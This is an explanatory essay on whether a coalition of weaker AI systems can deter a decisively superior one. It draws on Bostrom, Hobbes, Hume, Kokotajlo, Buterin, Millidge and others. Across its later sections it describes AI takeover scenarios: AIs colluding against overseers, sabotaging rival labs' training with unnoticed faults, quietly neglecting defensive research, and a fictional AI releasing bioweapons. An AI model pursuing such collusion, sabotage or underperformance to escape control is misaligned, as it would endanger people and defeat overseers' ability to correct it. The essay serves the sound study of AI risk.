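# Can Many Less Capable AI Systems Check a Decisively Superior One?

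## What it means for weaker systems to check a stronger one

Some AI safety researchers expect that, in a world with several very capable AI systems, the systems would restrain one another, much as an alliance of states restrains a stronger neighbour. No single AI could coerce the rest, because the rest could combine to punish it. Critics answer that this works only among rough equals. To *check* a stronger agent here means to stop it from coercing others, or to make it lose more from coercion than it gains. The *leader* is the most capable AI system or project at a given time.

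Suppose the leader among eleven AI systems tells a weaker one to hand over a large block of its compute (chips, and the time to run programs on them), and threatens to disable the weaker one's systems if it refuses. The leader has also rewritten its own code so that it cannot back down. The ten weaker systems and the people and organisations they act for (their human principals) have agreed to refuse such demands and to join in punishing whoever makes such a threat. Does that agreement bind an agent stronger than all of them?

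The leader's move is a *coercive commitment*, a binding threat to harm others unless they give way. The ten systems and their principals form a *coalition*. They threaten a *sanction* in return, a penalty that others impose on an agent for breaking a norm, either by harming it or by withholding something it needs. Refusing the leader's demand lowers what it can gain, and the sanction raises what it stands to lose. If the leader weighs only its expected gain G, the damage C that a sanction would do and the probability p that the sanction lands, it holds back when p × C > G. For example, if the compute is worth 100 to the leader and the sanction would do 400 in damage, the leader holds back when the sanction has more than a one in four chance of landing. A larger lead probably lowers both p and C, since a stronger system is harder to hit and recovers faster.

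Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that an agent which chooses purely by expected consequences will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and will itself give in to credible threats. Each agent therefore wants to commit first, as in the game of Chicken, where the driver who throws out the steering wheel wins. The coalition's promise to refuse is also a commitment of this kind, and it helps only if the leader learns of it before committing to its own threat. If both sides commit without knowing what the other has done, they fight. Kokotajlo held these views tentatively and was not certain that the problem is a big one. One of his reasons for thinking that AIs might make more threats than people do is that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against, which makes the size of the leader's lead relevant.

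### When "decisive" settles the matter by definition

A world is *multipolar* when several agents hold comparable power and none dominates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines the contrasting term, *singleton*, as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine (one far better than humans at nearly everything) that nobody could threaten. So would a moral code that enough agents adopt and enforce on one another, provided it is detailed enough to steer behaviour across the whole world. The pact among the ten systems is too narrow to qualify, since it forbids only one kind of conduct. If the pact grew to cover much more, the coalition itself could become a singleton.

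The other central term, *decisive strategic advantage*, comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others combined. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) mostly applies the term to a state or company that keeps control of its AI, while *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) applies it to AIs that act against humanity. Carlsmith calls the advantage "unilateral" when one AI could take over without the cooperation of any other.

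With either kind of holder, the answer to the opening question is no by definition. If "decisive" means able to beat everyone else combined, then a coalition of everyone else loses, whatever its members have agreed. That conclusion carries no information about any actual AI system. The empirical questions are how large a lead must be before it becomes decisive, and whether the others can act before it gets that large.

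There may be no sharp point at which an AI becomes decisively superior. Carlsmith points out that an attempt at takeover succeeds with some probability, so the world might see a succession of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the surroundings. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Wu (2022), in a student dissertation titled *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, argues that an AI can be superintelligent and still lack a decisive advantage, because dominance depends on how far it is ahead of its rivals and whether its lead lasts long enough to use.

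An AI also needs less of an advantage to coerce others than to dominate them. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) uses "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe, and notes that an AI which turns on its creators may only want room to act and protection from stronger AIs. The leader in the opening case wants a block of compute. To get it by coercion, the leader has to be able to hurt one victim and escape the consequences, and it might manage both while far from able to run the world.

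Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing its own development. A bioweapon that spared only a chosen few might be decisive for a terrorist group but not for a democracy, which would be unwilling to use it. The same test applies to the coalition, because its sanctions won't deter anyone if its members would never carry them out.

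### Time, capability and resources

People measure leads in at least three ways. The first is time, as when Amadori and colleagues quote the AI analyst Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if progress became very rapid. The second is the *capability gap*, the part of a lead that lies in skill. People measure it by test scores or by an *Elo gap*, a difference in rating that predicts how often the stronger player beats the weaker. The third is resources, such as money, chips, electricity and armies.

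A project can become far more productive and still have only a modest share of the world's resources. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants debated how much more productive a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become to outcompete the rest of the world. The researcher Paul Christiano noted that a 10,000-fold increase would still leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce the whole world if it can match the right part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano added that if the ability to do AI research suddenly became the resource that mattered most, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could find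 itself with 90 percent, though he thought such an abrupt change fairly unlikely.

The three measures can give different results, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the leader reaches a certain level of skill in January and its ten rivals reach it in April, so that it is three months ahead. If skill doubles every twelve months, the leader is better by a factor of about 1.2. If skill doubles every month, it is better by a factor of 8. Suppose also that the leader has 5 percent of the world's AI chips and each rival has 6 percent, so that the coalition has twelve times the leader's resources in both cases. If strength were simply skill times chips, the coalition would have 60 units against the leader's 6 when progress is slow, and 60 against 40 when it is fast. In the fast case, the coalition stays ahead only while at least seven of the ten rivals work together. Simple multiplication may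 also overstate the coalition's strength, since some tasks could be beyond weaker systems however many of them run.

The early years of the atomic bomb are a real example of a technological lead, but people still disagree about what they prove. The United States tested a bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union followed in 1949. Wu takes the outcome as evidence that the gap was too small for dominance. One member of Grace's reading group thought the Americans could have dominated the world if they had attacked Soviet cities straight away and kept building bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. The outcome also depended on whether American leaders were willing to attack. Pimpale recounts that several senior officers favoured a preventive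 war, but Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll. The four-year lead in atomic weapons is therefore weak evidence about what a four-year lead in another technology would mean, especially since the United States had few bombs and little wish to use them.

### How many agents a "single" AI is

"Ten against one" is also misleading because an operator can run many copies of the same trained model at once. The leader might consist of millions of copies, and so might each of its rivals. Carlsmith tentatively suggests counting AI instances as one agent if they share a lineage and work towards the same consequences in the world. Copies of one model with the same goals would then be one agent, together with any successors they train to share those goals. AIs from different companies that happen to want similar things would be separate agents, as would copies that each care about their own fate.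 Carlsmith compares the two kinds of copies to an altruist's clones, who all count as the altruist in the relevant sense, and an egoist's clones, who are separate people.

The case compares the two sides' resources, skill and unity. Wu grants advocates of single-AI dominance that the parts of one AI share its interests, so betrayal never happens. On Carlsmith's way of counting, that holds only if the AI's copies share goals. If each copy wanted to ensure its own survival, the leader would also have to hold a coalition together. The ten weaker systems have that problem from the start because they answer to different principals. Their strength therefore depends as much on how many of them would keep the agreement as on how many chips they hold.

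### The five things a check requires

Pimpale borrows the conditions for credible retaliation from nuclear strategy. The victim's leaders must be able and willing to strike back, their weapons must survive the first strike, and the retaliation must hurt the attacker in a way the attacker cares about. A coalition of weaker systems must first notice the threat and agree on a joint response. It must then act, hurt the stronger system and survive that system's reply.

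Weaker systems can easily notice a threat that the leader announces to everyone, but they have more trouble when the leader approaches one victim in private or prepares in secret. Some capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, remain effective after their owner reveals them, while others, such as the drone swarm in Pimpale's example, are useful only while secret. The relevant evidence comes from experiments in which weaker AI systems watch stronger ones for hidden misbehaviour, and from studies of *correlated errors*, which are mistakes that different systems make on the same cases, so that adding more watchers catches little more.

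Coalition members can fail to agree even when they all mean well. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that both commit to punish bullying but use different formulas for a fair division, so a demand that seems reasonable to one looks like bullying to the other. When they meet years later, they go to war. Some members may also prefer to side with the leader. *Collusion*, secret or unsanctioned cooperation among AIs that were meant to act independently or to watch one another, is a particular danger for the humans in the coalition. Carlsmith argues that the AIs strong enough to hold the leader back might also be strong enough, together with the leader, to overpower everyone else. Formal models of collective punishment and records of how AI agents behave in groups both provide evidence about agreement.

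The coalition must also act before the leader is too far ahead to check. How long it has depends largely on the speed of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Early writers thought this could take hours to weeks. Pimpale expects months to years if current methods continue, which would let several projects advance at the same time. Wu adds that rivals only need a way to block domination, and that this usually takes less time to build than the means to dominate. Models of lead times and measurements of the pace of AI progress are the relevant evidence.

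How much a sanction hurts the leader depends on what the leader needs. Shelters and missile defences can reduce the damage from nuclear retaliation, and a dictator indifferent to citizens' deaths may not be deterred by it. Similarly, an AI with copies in many places might be little affected by the loss of one data centre but still depend on power stations, chip factories or customers. Withholding what it needs could then work even if attacking it would not. Laboratory games in which people punish a stronger player and chess matches between a crowd and a champion give some evidence about whether weaker parties can check a stronger one, though neither involves an opponent that can disable the other side.

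Last, the coalition has to survive the leader's response. Nuclear planners distinguish a counterforce strike, which targets the enemy's weapons, from decapitation, which targets its leadership. In the opening case, the equivalents would be breaking into the ten systems before they can respond and cutting them off from the humans who authorise the sanction. Models of attack and defence are relevant here, as are tests of how well AI systems break into computers.

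If each of the five steps had an independent 80 percent chance of success, all five would succeed about 33 percent of the time. Under the rule given earlier, the leader's loss from the sanction would then have to be a little over three times its hoped-for gain. In practice the steps are not independent, because the skill a leader uses to hide its preparations may also help it attack faster and harden its defences.

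In a 2007 talk at Stanford, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a hopeful scenario in which a large population of AIs and humans would live under a constitution that each has an interest in enforcing. He thought humans would probably be too slow to monitor the AIs, but other AIs could do it.

On the opposing view, which Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI could easily neutralise everyone else's defences, whatever the others had agreed. Its proponents expect AIs that do AI research to widen even a small lead until nobody can catch up. Bostrom adds that an actor with a decisive lead could use it to stop rivals from ever trying to catch up.

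## The argument that a population of AIs can restrain its strongest member

The idea that many weaker parties can restrain a stronger one is much older than AI. Thomas Hobbes gave a version of it in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that people differ so little in strength and quickness of mind that the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thought people were even closer in mental ability than in strength, because practical judgement comes from experience, which everyone gains at about the same rate.

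Hobbes argued that if anybody can kill anybody, everybody has reason to fear the others and strike first. He concluded that only a common power that overawes them all can keep the peace, not that the weak keep the strong in order. Such a power resembles a singleton on the scale of one country. He also saw that the argument fails if one party is strong enough. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, he wrote, with God in mind, that a being with irresistible power would rule everyone else by nature, without needing their consent.

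In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed "approximate equality" among five facts about human beings that explain why every legal system contains certain basic rules. He meant that no individual is powerful enough to dominate the rest without help for more than a short time, since even the strongest has to sleep. Everyone therefore has something to gain from a system of mutual restraint. States are much less equal than people, and Hart thought this was one reason why international law could not rely on organised sanctions as domestic law does. He treated vulnerability as a separate fact, arguing that rules against killing would serve no purpose if people had unbreakable shells.

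Hobbes and Hart share the premise that nobody can hold off all the others alone. This is true of humans because their abilities fall within a narrow range and everyone is physically vulnerable at times. Neither condition necessarily holds for AI. An operator can run as many copies of a system as the hardware allows, the copies do not sleep, and some can survive the destruction of others. Anyone who applies the argument to AIs therefore has to explain what would prevent the strongest one from holding off all the rest.

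### Rivals and specialists

David Brin, a science-fiction writer and astrophysicist, wants to use rivalry among AIs to restrain them. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he argued that people stay free when they can watch the powerful as closely as the powerful watch them. He extended this argument to AI in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a 2023 *Wired* essay. Brin thinks people who face a hostile AI will need other AIs, just as someone who faces a clever, hostile lawyer hires a clever lawyer too. Markets, courts, elections and science already make ambitious people compete under rules. He wants AIs to compete under similar rules, with rewards for those that report another's misconduct.

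Nobody can hold an AI to account if it can copy itself without limit or change its identity at will. Brin therefore proposes that each advanced AI carry a registered identity, tied to hardware in a known place, and that people and other AIs refuse to deal with any AI that lacks one. How well this works depends on whether the strongest AI still needs customers or partners. The rewards for reporting help only if a weaker AI can recognise what a stronger one is doing and somebody can act on the report.

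Craig Kaplan, an entrepreneur, wants to give millions of people a personal superintelligence and link these systems into networks. In *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Liron Shapira recounts that Kaplan puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10 percent and believes such networks could bring it below 0.01 percent, because the AIs could check each other's work faster than humans can think. Kaplan and Shapira disagreed about whether peaceful AIs could survive beside a "Caesar" AI that wants to conquer everything. Fast checking does not settle that dispute, since the peaceful AIs could notice the conqueror early and still lose to it.

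K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether there has to be a strongest agent. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world of "comprehensive AI services", in which each service performs a particular task, such as translating a text or designing a chip, with limited time and resources. Building a new service is also a task, as *Multipolar AI is Underrated* explains in summarizing the idea, so services can automate AI research too. Together, they can come to do everything people would want from a general agent. Progress could become very fast without any single system rewriting itself.

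In Drexler's picture, the services also provide protection, because a world that has already used highly capable AI to strengthen its security need not be vulnerable when somebody later builds a dangerous agent. He thought people could make collusion among the services difficult by varying their designs, training and information. His argument therefore requires the defences to come before the agent. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* acknowledges that developers are moving towards more agentic systems, and it proposes embedding specialised AIs in a system of checks and balances early on. Drexler's approach also does less to prevent domination by people than domination by a rogue AI, because one company can own many services, and a company with the best service in every field would have much the same lead as a company with the best agent.

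### A leader that can beat each rival but not all of them

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) accepts that one AI may be ahead of every other but argues that it would still probably fail to dominate. He starts from strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a player with more land has more cities, research and soldiers, and uses them to take more land. A human player who gets far enough ahead of computer opponents cannot lose, but human opponents see where the leader's growth is heading and form an alliance to stop it. Millidge expects AIs that emerge at roughly the same time to behave like the human players. The first might beat any single rival, but it could not beat several at once.

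A made-up example shows why the timing matters. Suppose the leader starts with a strength of 2 and each of ten rivals has a strength of 1, so any three rivals can outmatch it together. The leader's strength doubles every three months and theirs every four. After one year the leader has 32 and each rival has 8, so outmatching it takes five rivals. After two years it takes nine. After three years the leader has 8,192 and all ten rivals together have only 5,120, so they can no longer outmatch it. If everyone grew at the same rate, three rivals would be enough at any time.

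Millidge gives several reasons to expect the leader not to pull away like this. AI developers currently have to multiply the resources they put into training to get steady improvements. Training a successor takes three to six months, and chips and power plants take months or years to obtain. If the leader's capability takes longer to double than the nearest rival takes to catch up, the leader gains little from being first. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes a similar view from Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough. He says no new model will gain a decisive advantage, because new models need so much capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far arrived in a smooth progression.

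The analogy with games has limits, some of which Millidge points out. Players can communicate instantly and mostly care about winning, whereas historical states communicated slowly and had other goals too. He suggests that until about the seventeenth century empires stopped growing mainly because of internal problems, and that rival coalitions became the main restraint only afterwards. AIs might have few internal problems, because their parts could exchange information vastly faster than people can talk and might not include officials who put their own interests first. A large AI would then face only the second restraint, a coalition of rivals.

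A successful coalition would not necessarily protect its members, either. In the games Millidge describes, the alliances usually settle into two blocs of nearly equal strength that fight each other until the end. That prevents a singleton, but a strong member could still coerce a weak one whose loss would not upset the balance. The strongest AI could also attack before any coalition forms. Millidge thinks the quickest way to win would be to break into rival laboratories and sabotage their training, perhaps with small faults that nobody notices. He believes computer security generally favours the defender, but suspects that an AI that had improved itself many times would be very good at such attacks.

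### Plural AI and the rule of law

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, wants many people to have access to powerful AI because he fears concentrated power more than misuse. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026), he contrasts a single very powerful AI, built by the first trustworthy people able to do so, with a "messy" world of many AIs. He expects accidents and malicious use in the second world. But he argues that societies with many centres of power have lasted longer and done more for their people, and that extreme concentrations of power caused some of the last century's worst catastrophes. He concludes that anyone who thinks AI is an exception should have to prove it with more than thought experiments.

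In the interview *Plural AI* (Naam, 2026), Naam says he would like AI developers to use each other's systems to check each other's systems. He thinks several competing companies with closed models are much safer than one, and that models anyone can download further reduce the danger of monopoly. Wide access also lets people who run websites and other infrastructure find weaknesses in their own systems. He expects break-ins to become more common at first, because attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders, but he expects defenders to gain the advantage in the long run.

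Naam said that to change his mind, he would need to be convinced that a single AI model, acting alone, could create a serious risk of human extinction. This is close to what the two sides disagree about. His historical cases all involve human rulers who needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and who lost power when enough of those people stopped obeying. They show that concentrated power is dangerous, but they provide little evidence about whether weaker parties could stop a ruler who needed nobody's help. Rod Deyo, a reader of Naam's essay, objected that a diversity of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would not make the world safer.

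The economist Robin Hanson's argument does not require the parties to be close to equal. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, he compared a future with vastly more capable robots to choosing a country in which to retire. A retiree may have few skills to offer the local workers and mostly needs them to respect property rights. Hanson thought humans could live well for a long time if robots kept peace with them using the same law they used among themselves. Robbing humans would then weaken rules the robots relied on in dealing with each other.

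This argument depends on a population of strong AIs that want protection from one another. As Millidge notes, a single dominant AI could abolish or ignore property rights, and economists who write about wealth after the arrival of general AI usually assume, often without saying so, that many AIs exist. Even with many strong AIs, the law might not cover everyone. Colonial powers enforced property rights among their own citizens while taking land from conquered peoples, and the seizures did not destroy property law at home. Strong AIs could likewise keep a strict peace among themselves without protecting weaker ones.

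### Buterin's case that the defenders would advance too

The debate over *AI 2027* has produced the most detailed argument about defence. Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published this scenario in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs soon far surpass humans. In the darker of its two endings, OpenBrain fears losing to China, so it does not slow down to make its AIs safe. An AI called Consensus-1 ends up in control of the world, and in mid-2030 it secretly releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. The weapons infect almost everyone before a chemical spray triggers them, and drones hunt down the survivors.

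In *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik, 2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario acquires almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories and solar farms by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

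Buterin would combine several measures against disease. He estimates that ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light could cut airborne transmission by a factor of four, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune defences of the airways by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying these gives a factor of 18, within his overall estimate of 10 to 20. An outbreak dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average, and he concludes that the measures would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. Standard estimates for measles are about 12 to 18 new infections per case in a population without immunity, so a tenfold cut would be too small, and even an eighteenfold cut would only just be enough. The multiplication also assumes that the measures do not overlap.

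Devices that read the genetic sequences of unfamiliar viruses in the air could also raise the alarm before a weapon had spread everywhere. In the longer term, Buterin imagines a wearable device that prints and injects a treatment as soon as it detects an infection or a poison. He admits that these defences do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules), but he thinks those weapons could not produce a sudden, complete victory.

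The biological defences depend on three preconditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control them all.
- Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defences and disable them at once.
- It must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

Buterin thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments buy their security systems from one supplier or develop some locally. On the second, he expects computer security to favour defenders eventually. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would do great damage, but if everyone had one, developers would find the bugs before releasing their software. His evidence includes a survey, compiled by an AI research tool, that shows bugs per thousand lines of code falling. This is weak support, and Buterin says he is more optimistic than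 most experts. He also argues that if millions of superintelligent copies cannot write secure code for critical systems, people should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes.

For the third precondition, he wants media to be less centralised and personal AIs to be loyal to their users. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an analyst that is only slightly less capable. Equipping everyone in time would be hard, so he suggests that it may be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

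Buterin does not expect humans to win such a war easily, and says it would still be extremely dangerous. He hopes that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose. Whether the AI would be deterred depends on what happens after a failed attack. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attacker loses nothing by failing, ten independent attempts give it a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In that case, defence delays a successful attack, but deterrence also requires that the defenders can hurt the attacker.

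He writes that defence is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets far ahead and nobody else keeps up even partly. He concludes that this makes policies that spread technology and prevent a wide lead more valuable, and makes a race to build one dominant AI for the good side more dangerous. He calls his arguments speculative and says that nobody should act as though they were nearly certain.

### Surviving an attack and winning a war

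Kokotajlo replied to Buterin point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He accepted that the three preconditions might prevent a single decisive strike, but argued that they would not stop Consensus-1 from winning the war that followed. Even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to defeat an enormous army of robots and drones built by the economies of the United States and China. He also conceded that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, more like a drawn-out war than a single strike, but he thought humanity's position would be grim either way.

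Kokotajlo answers the charge that everyone else stays passive by saying that the others have lost their independence by then. The published scenario does not spell this out, but he imagines that in 2028 the leading AIs and their companies buy, join with or crush their competitors. The new technologies of 2029 then come almost entirely from AIs on the leader's side. Nobody in the darker ending works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the personal AIs Buterin wants could not exist in time.

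The objection about allies also applies to defensive technology. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski pointed out that AI would develop this technology, and that in the scenario all the best AIs are working together. If a defense such as filling buildings with sensors could block a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

Tom Davidson doubted that the AIs could do this unnoticed. OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects and compare their list with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would look suspicious, and the company could then train the AI to stop holding back. Kokotajlo replied that experts could already list reforms that OpenAI should make to prevent a concentration of power. He said that OpenAI is not carrying out most of them, and that people do not agree that this proves bad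 intent. An AI could likewise fund many impressive safety projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden thought that pressure from the whole of OpenBrain would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agreed, but he had been imagining that the company's leaders trusted the AI and only a few junior employees did not.

In the exchange, Kokotajlo and Davidson also guessed at how large a lead would be dangerous. Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead was probably too large for friendly AIs to overcome during a very fast takeoff. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months. Davidson considered a six-month delay acceptable, since building physical infrastructure takes years and would slow the attacker as well. Their disagreement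 is partly about whether the leader could win quickly with software and persuasion or would first need factories and armies.

A coalition may also have to act while its members still trust the leader. The security engineer Zack Korman, in another debate with Shapira, said that humanity could easily defeat "a country of Einsteins in a data center", if necessary by bombing the company that had lost control of it. Shapira answered that a billion such minds, thinking ten times faster than people, could take over the world. Korman's plan might work against an AI running in a few known buildings, but in the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the government that would have to order the strike trusts the AI and has given it military power.

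### The premise each version needs

Each version of the argument depends on a premise that it cannot do without.

| Version | Indispensable premise |
|---|---|
| Hobbes and Hart | Even the strongest party is vulnerable, and it cannot hold off all the others alone for long. |
| Brin | AIs remain separate and identifiable, and the leader needs something that the others can withhold. |
| Drexler | Strong defences are in place before anyone builds a dangerous general agent. |
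| Millidge | The rivals combine while their joint strength still exceeds the leader's. |
| Naam | No AI model can threaten human survival by itself. |
| Hanson | The strongest AIs need, for their own dealings, the same law that protects weaker parties. |
| Buterin | AIs not far behind the leader build defences, and they do not work for the leader. |

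## The argument that a large lead puts one system beyond punishment

In section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a case without the rough equality on which Hobbes and Hart relied. A species lives among people and can reason, but is so much weaker in body and mind that it could never make anyone feel its resentment, however badly it was provoked. Hume thought a sense of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but the creatures could not expect justice. They would keep their possessions only as long as people let them, and their only protection would be human "compassion and kindness".

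Hume believed that people keep to rules of justice and property because the rules are useful, and that the strong gain nothing by keeping them with someone who cannot resist. Many moral philosophers reject this as an account of what the strong owe the weak, but it is more plausible as a prediction of how the strong will behave. Hume thought humanity would still require the strong to treat the weak gently, but even that restraint may not last. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America led them to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in dealing with them.

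His next example is more hopeful. He thought that men acting together had enough bodily force to keep women in slavery, but that women could commonly "break the confederacy" by winning men over. A weak group can sometimes protect itself by dividing a strong one, as long as the strong group's members have separate attachments. A leading system whose copies all share the same goals would not be divisible in this way.

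The rule is that a leader holds back when p × C > G, where p is the chance that a sanction takes effect, C is the damage it does and G is the leader's gain. Hume's creatures are an extreme case because they can do no damage, so C is zero. A leader can escape punishment with a smaller lead than that. Since p cannot exceed 1, no agreement among the weaker systems can deter the leader once C falls below G. The same leader may therefore be deterred from seizing a small prize but not a large one.

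### Bostrom's argument in steps

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some project begins the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence before its rivals do, probably by months or years.
2. If the climb takes less time than that, or speeds up as it goes, the project becomes far more capable than anyone else.
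3. A large enough gap in capability amounts to a decisive strategic advantage.
4. An AI with such an advantage would probably use it, because the things that restrain human governments would restrain it less.
5. It could then stop rivals from ever catching up, and the result would be a singleton.

Bostrom supports the first step with a list of twentieth-century technology races, in which the nearest follower was typically a few months to a few years behind. Those technologies needed factories and large state programmes, whereas a trained AI model is a file that can be copied. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, Christiano says that security at the leading laboratories is too weak, so a very powerful system could well leak or be stolen while its developer delayed releasing it. Theft would shrink the lead of a company or a country, but it might not shrink the AI's lead,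 because on Carlsmith's way of counting, a stolen copy that pursues the same goals as the original is the same agent with more hardware.

The argument's second step depends on how long the climb in capability takes compared with how far the nearest rival is behind. If the rival is three months behind and the climb takes a week, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If the climb takes ten years, several projects go through it at the same time.

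The third step is harder to defend. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive advantage as a state's ability to get its way across every kind of power and stay in that position indefinitely. To gain one, a state would first have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it could accept. If a rival has 300 nuclear warheads and the leading state has an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that none gets through is about 5 percent. For even a 50 percent chance of losing no city, the leading state would need about a 99.8 percent chance of stopping each warhead. An AI that did not care about cities could accept far more damage, though a nuclear war could also wreck the power stations and chip factories it depended on.

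Matthew Barnett, a researcher who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, doubts the third step for another reason. He observes that one party rarely holds more than about 80 percent of the wealth among people, the power among nations or the revenue among businesses, so he starts from a low probability that any one AI could take over. He expects critics to call this evidence weak, and that criticism has some merit, because the people and organisations he compares all draw on the same narrow range of human ability and none of them can copy its best mind a million times.

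### The American nuclear monopoly

Bostrom tests the fourth step against the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. He thinks the country may have had, or could have obtained, a decisive military advantage. It could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible and threatened to strike any country that began a nuclear programme. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, among others, favoured threats or attacks of this kind. The United States could also have used its monopoly to bargain for a world government with sole control of nuclear weapons.

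The United States held its nuclear monopoly for years but had few bombs for much of that time. Figures later declassified by the US government put the stockpile at 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 a year later, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity, but not to bring about surrender by itself or stop the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe. The monopoly did not prevent smaller challenges either, since the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year before it had a bomb.

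So the Americans may have failed to dominate the world mostly because they couldn't, which would make the case poor evidence about restraint. Still, several things did restrain them, and some of these would apply to an AI more than others.

An AI would face a partial equivalent of the American shortage of bombs. Software can be copied quickly, but an AI that needed robots or new weapons would have to wait for factories to make them. Western Europe was in effect a hostage, because the Soviet army could have seized it in response to an American attack. A threat to people would not deter an AI that cared nothing for them, though a threat to its data centres might. The expected death toll also concerned American leaders. Whether it would concern an AI depends on its values, which a lead in capability does not determine.

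In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. A government that expects years of safety has little reason to hurry, but an AI with better forecasts might know that its lead was about to disappear and strike while it still could.

### What would hold an AI back

Bostrom gives reasons why human organisations seldom gamble everything on power. For a government, each extra piece of territory is usually worth less than the last, so it would not risk all it has on a 10 percent chance of ten times as much. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would be indifferent to that bet, and would take it if the chance rose to 11 percent. People also follow rules and social roles instead of maximising something. And they hesitate to take irreversible actions that nobody has tried, because they cannot predict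 the results, which a superintelligence might foresee more clearly.

He discusses distrust among conspirators in the most detail. Suppose 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and shut out the other 40. Nothing then stops 35 of the 60 from shutting out the remaining 25, or 20 of the 35 from then shutting out the other 15, so everyone has some reason to leave the existing rules alone. An AI that is one unified agent would not have this problem.

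Bostrom's last reason is that conquering the world by nuclear war would have taken an appalling toll, even for a country with a nuclear monopoly. He argues that a first strike would be far more tempting to an imaginary country so advanced that it could disarm all others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone.

Only some of these reasons follow from a lead. A larger lead makes conquest easier, and better forecasts reduce doubt about the outcome. But an AI could be far ahead and still value each additional resource less than the last, or keep to rules it learned from people. Developers train current models partly to imitate human text, and the models may pick up human caution as well as ambition. The point about conspirators holds only if the copies share goals. That condition also matters for the fifth step, because an AI that wants to rule for a long time must either keep its successors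 loyal or stop improving.

### Whether the stronger side would rather make a deal

In his second objection, Barnett accepts that an AI might be able to take over, but asks why it would want to. The AI would compare conquest with getting rich through trade and compromise under the law. War uses up resources and can go wrong, so two rational sides that are open to compromise usually have some deal that suits both of them better than fighting. He adds that if people are easy to defeat, they also pose little threat, so the AI gains less by defeating them. He puts the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 percent, and thinks it may be much more likely in the very long run.

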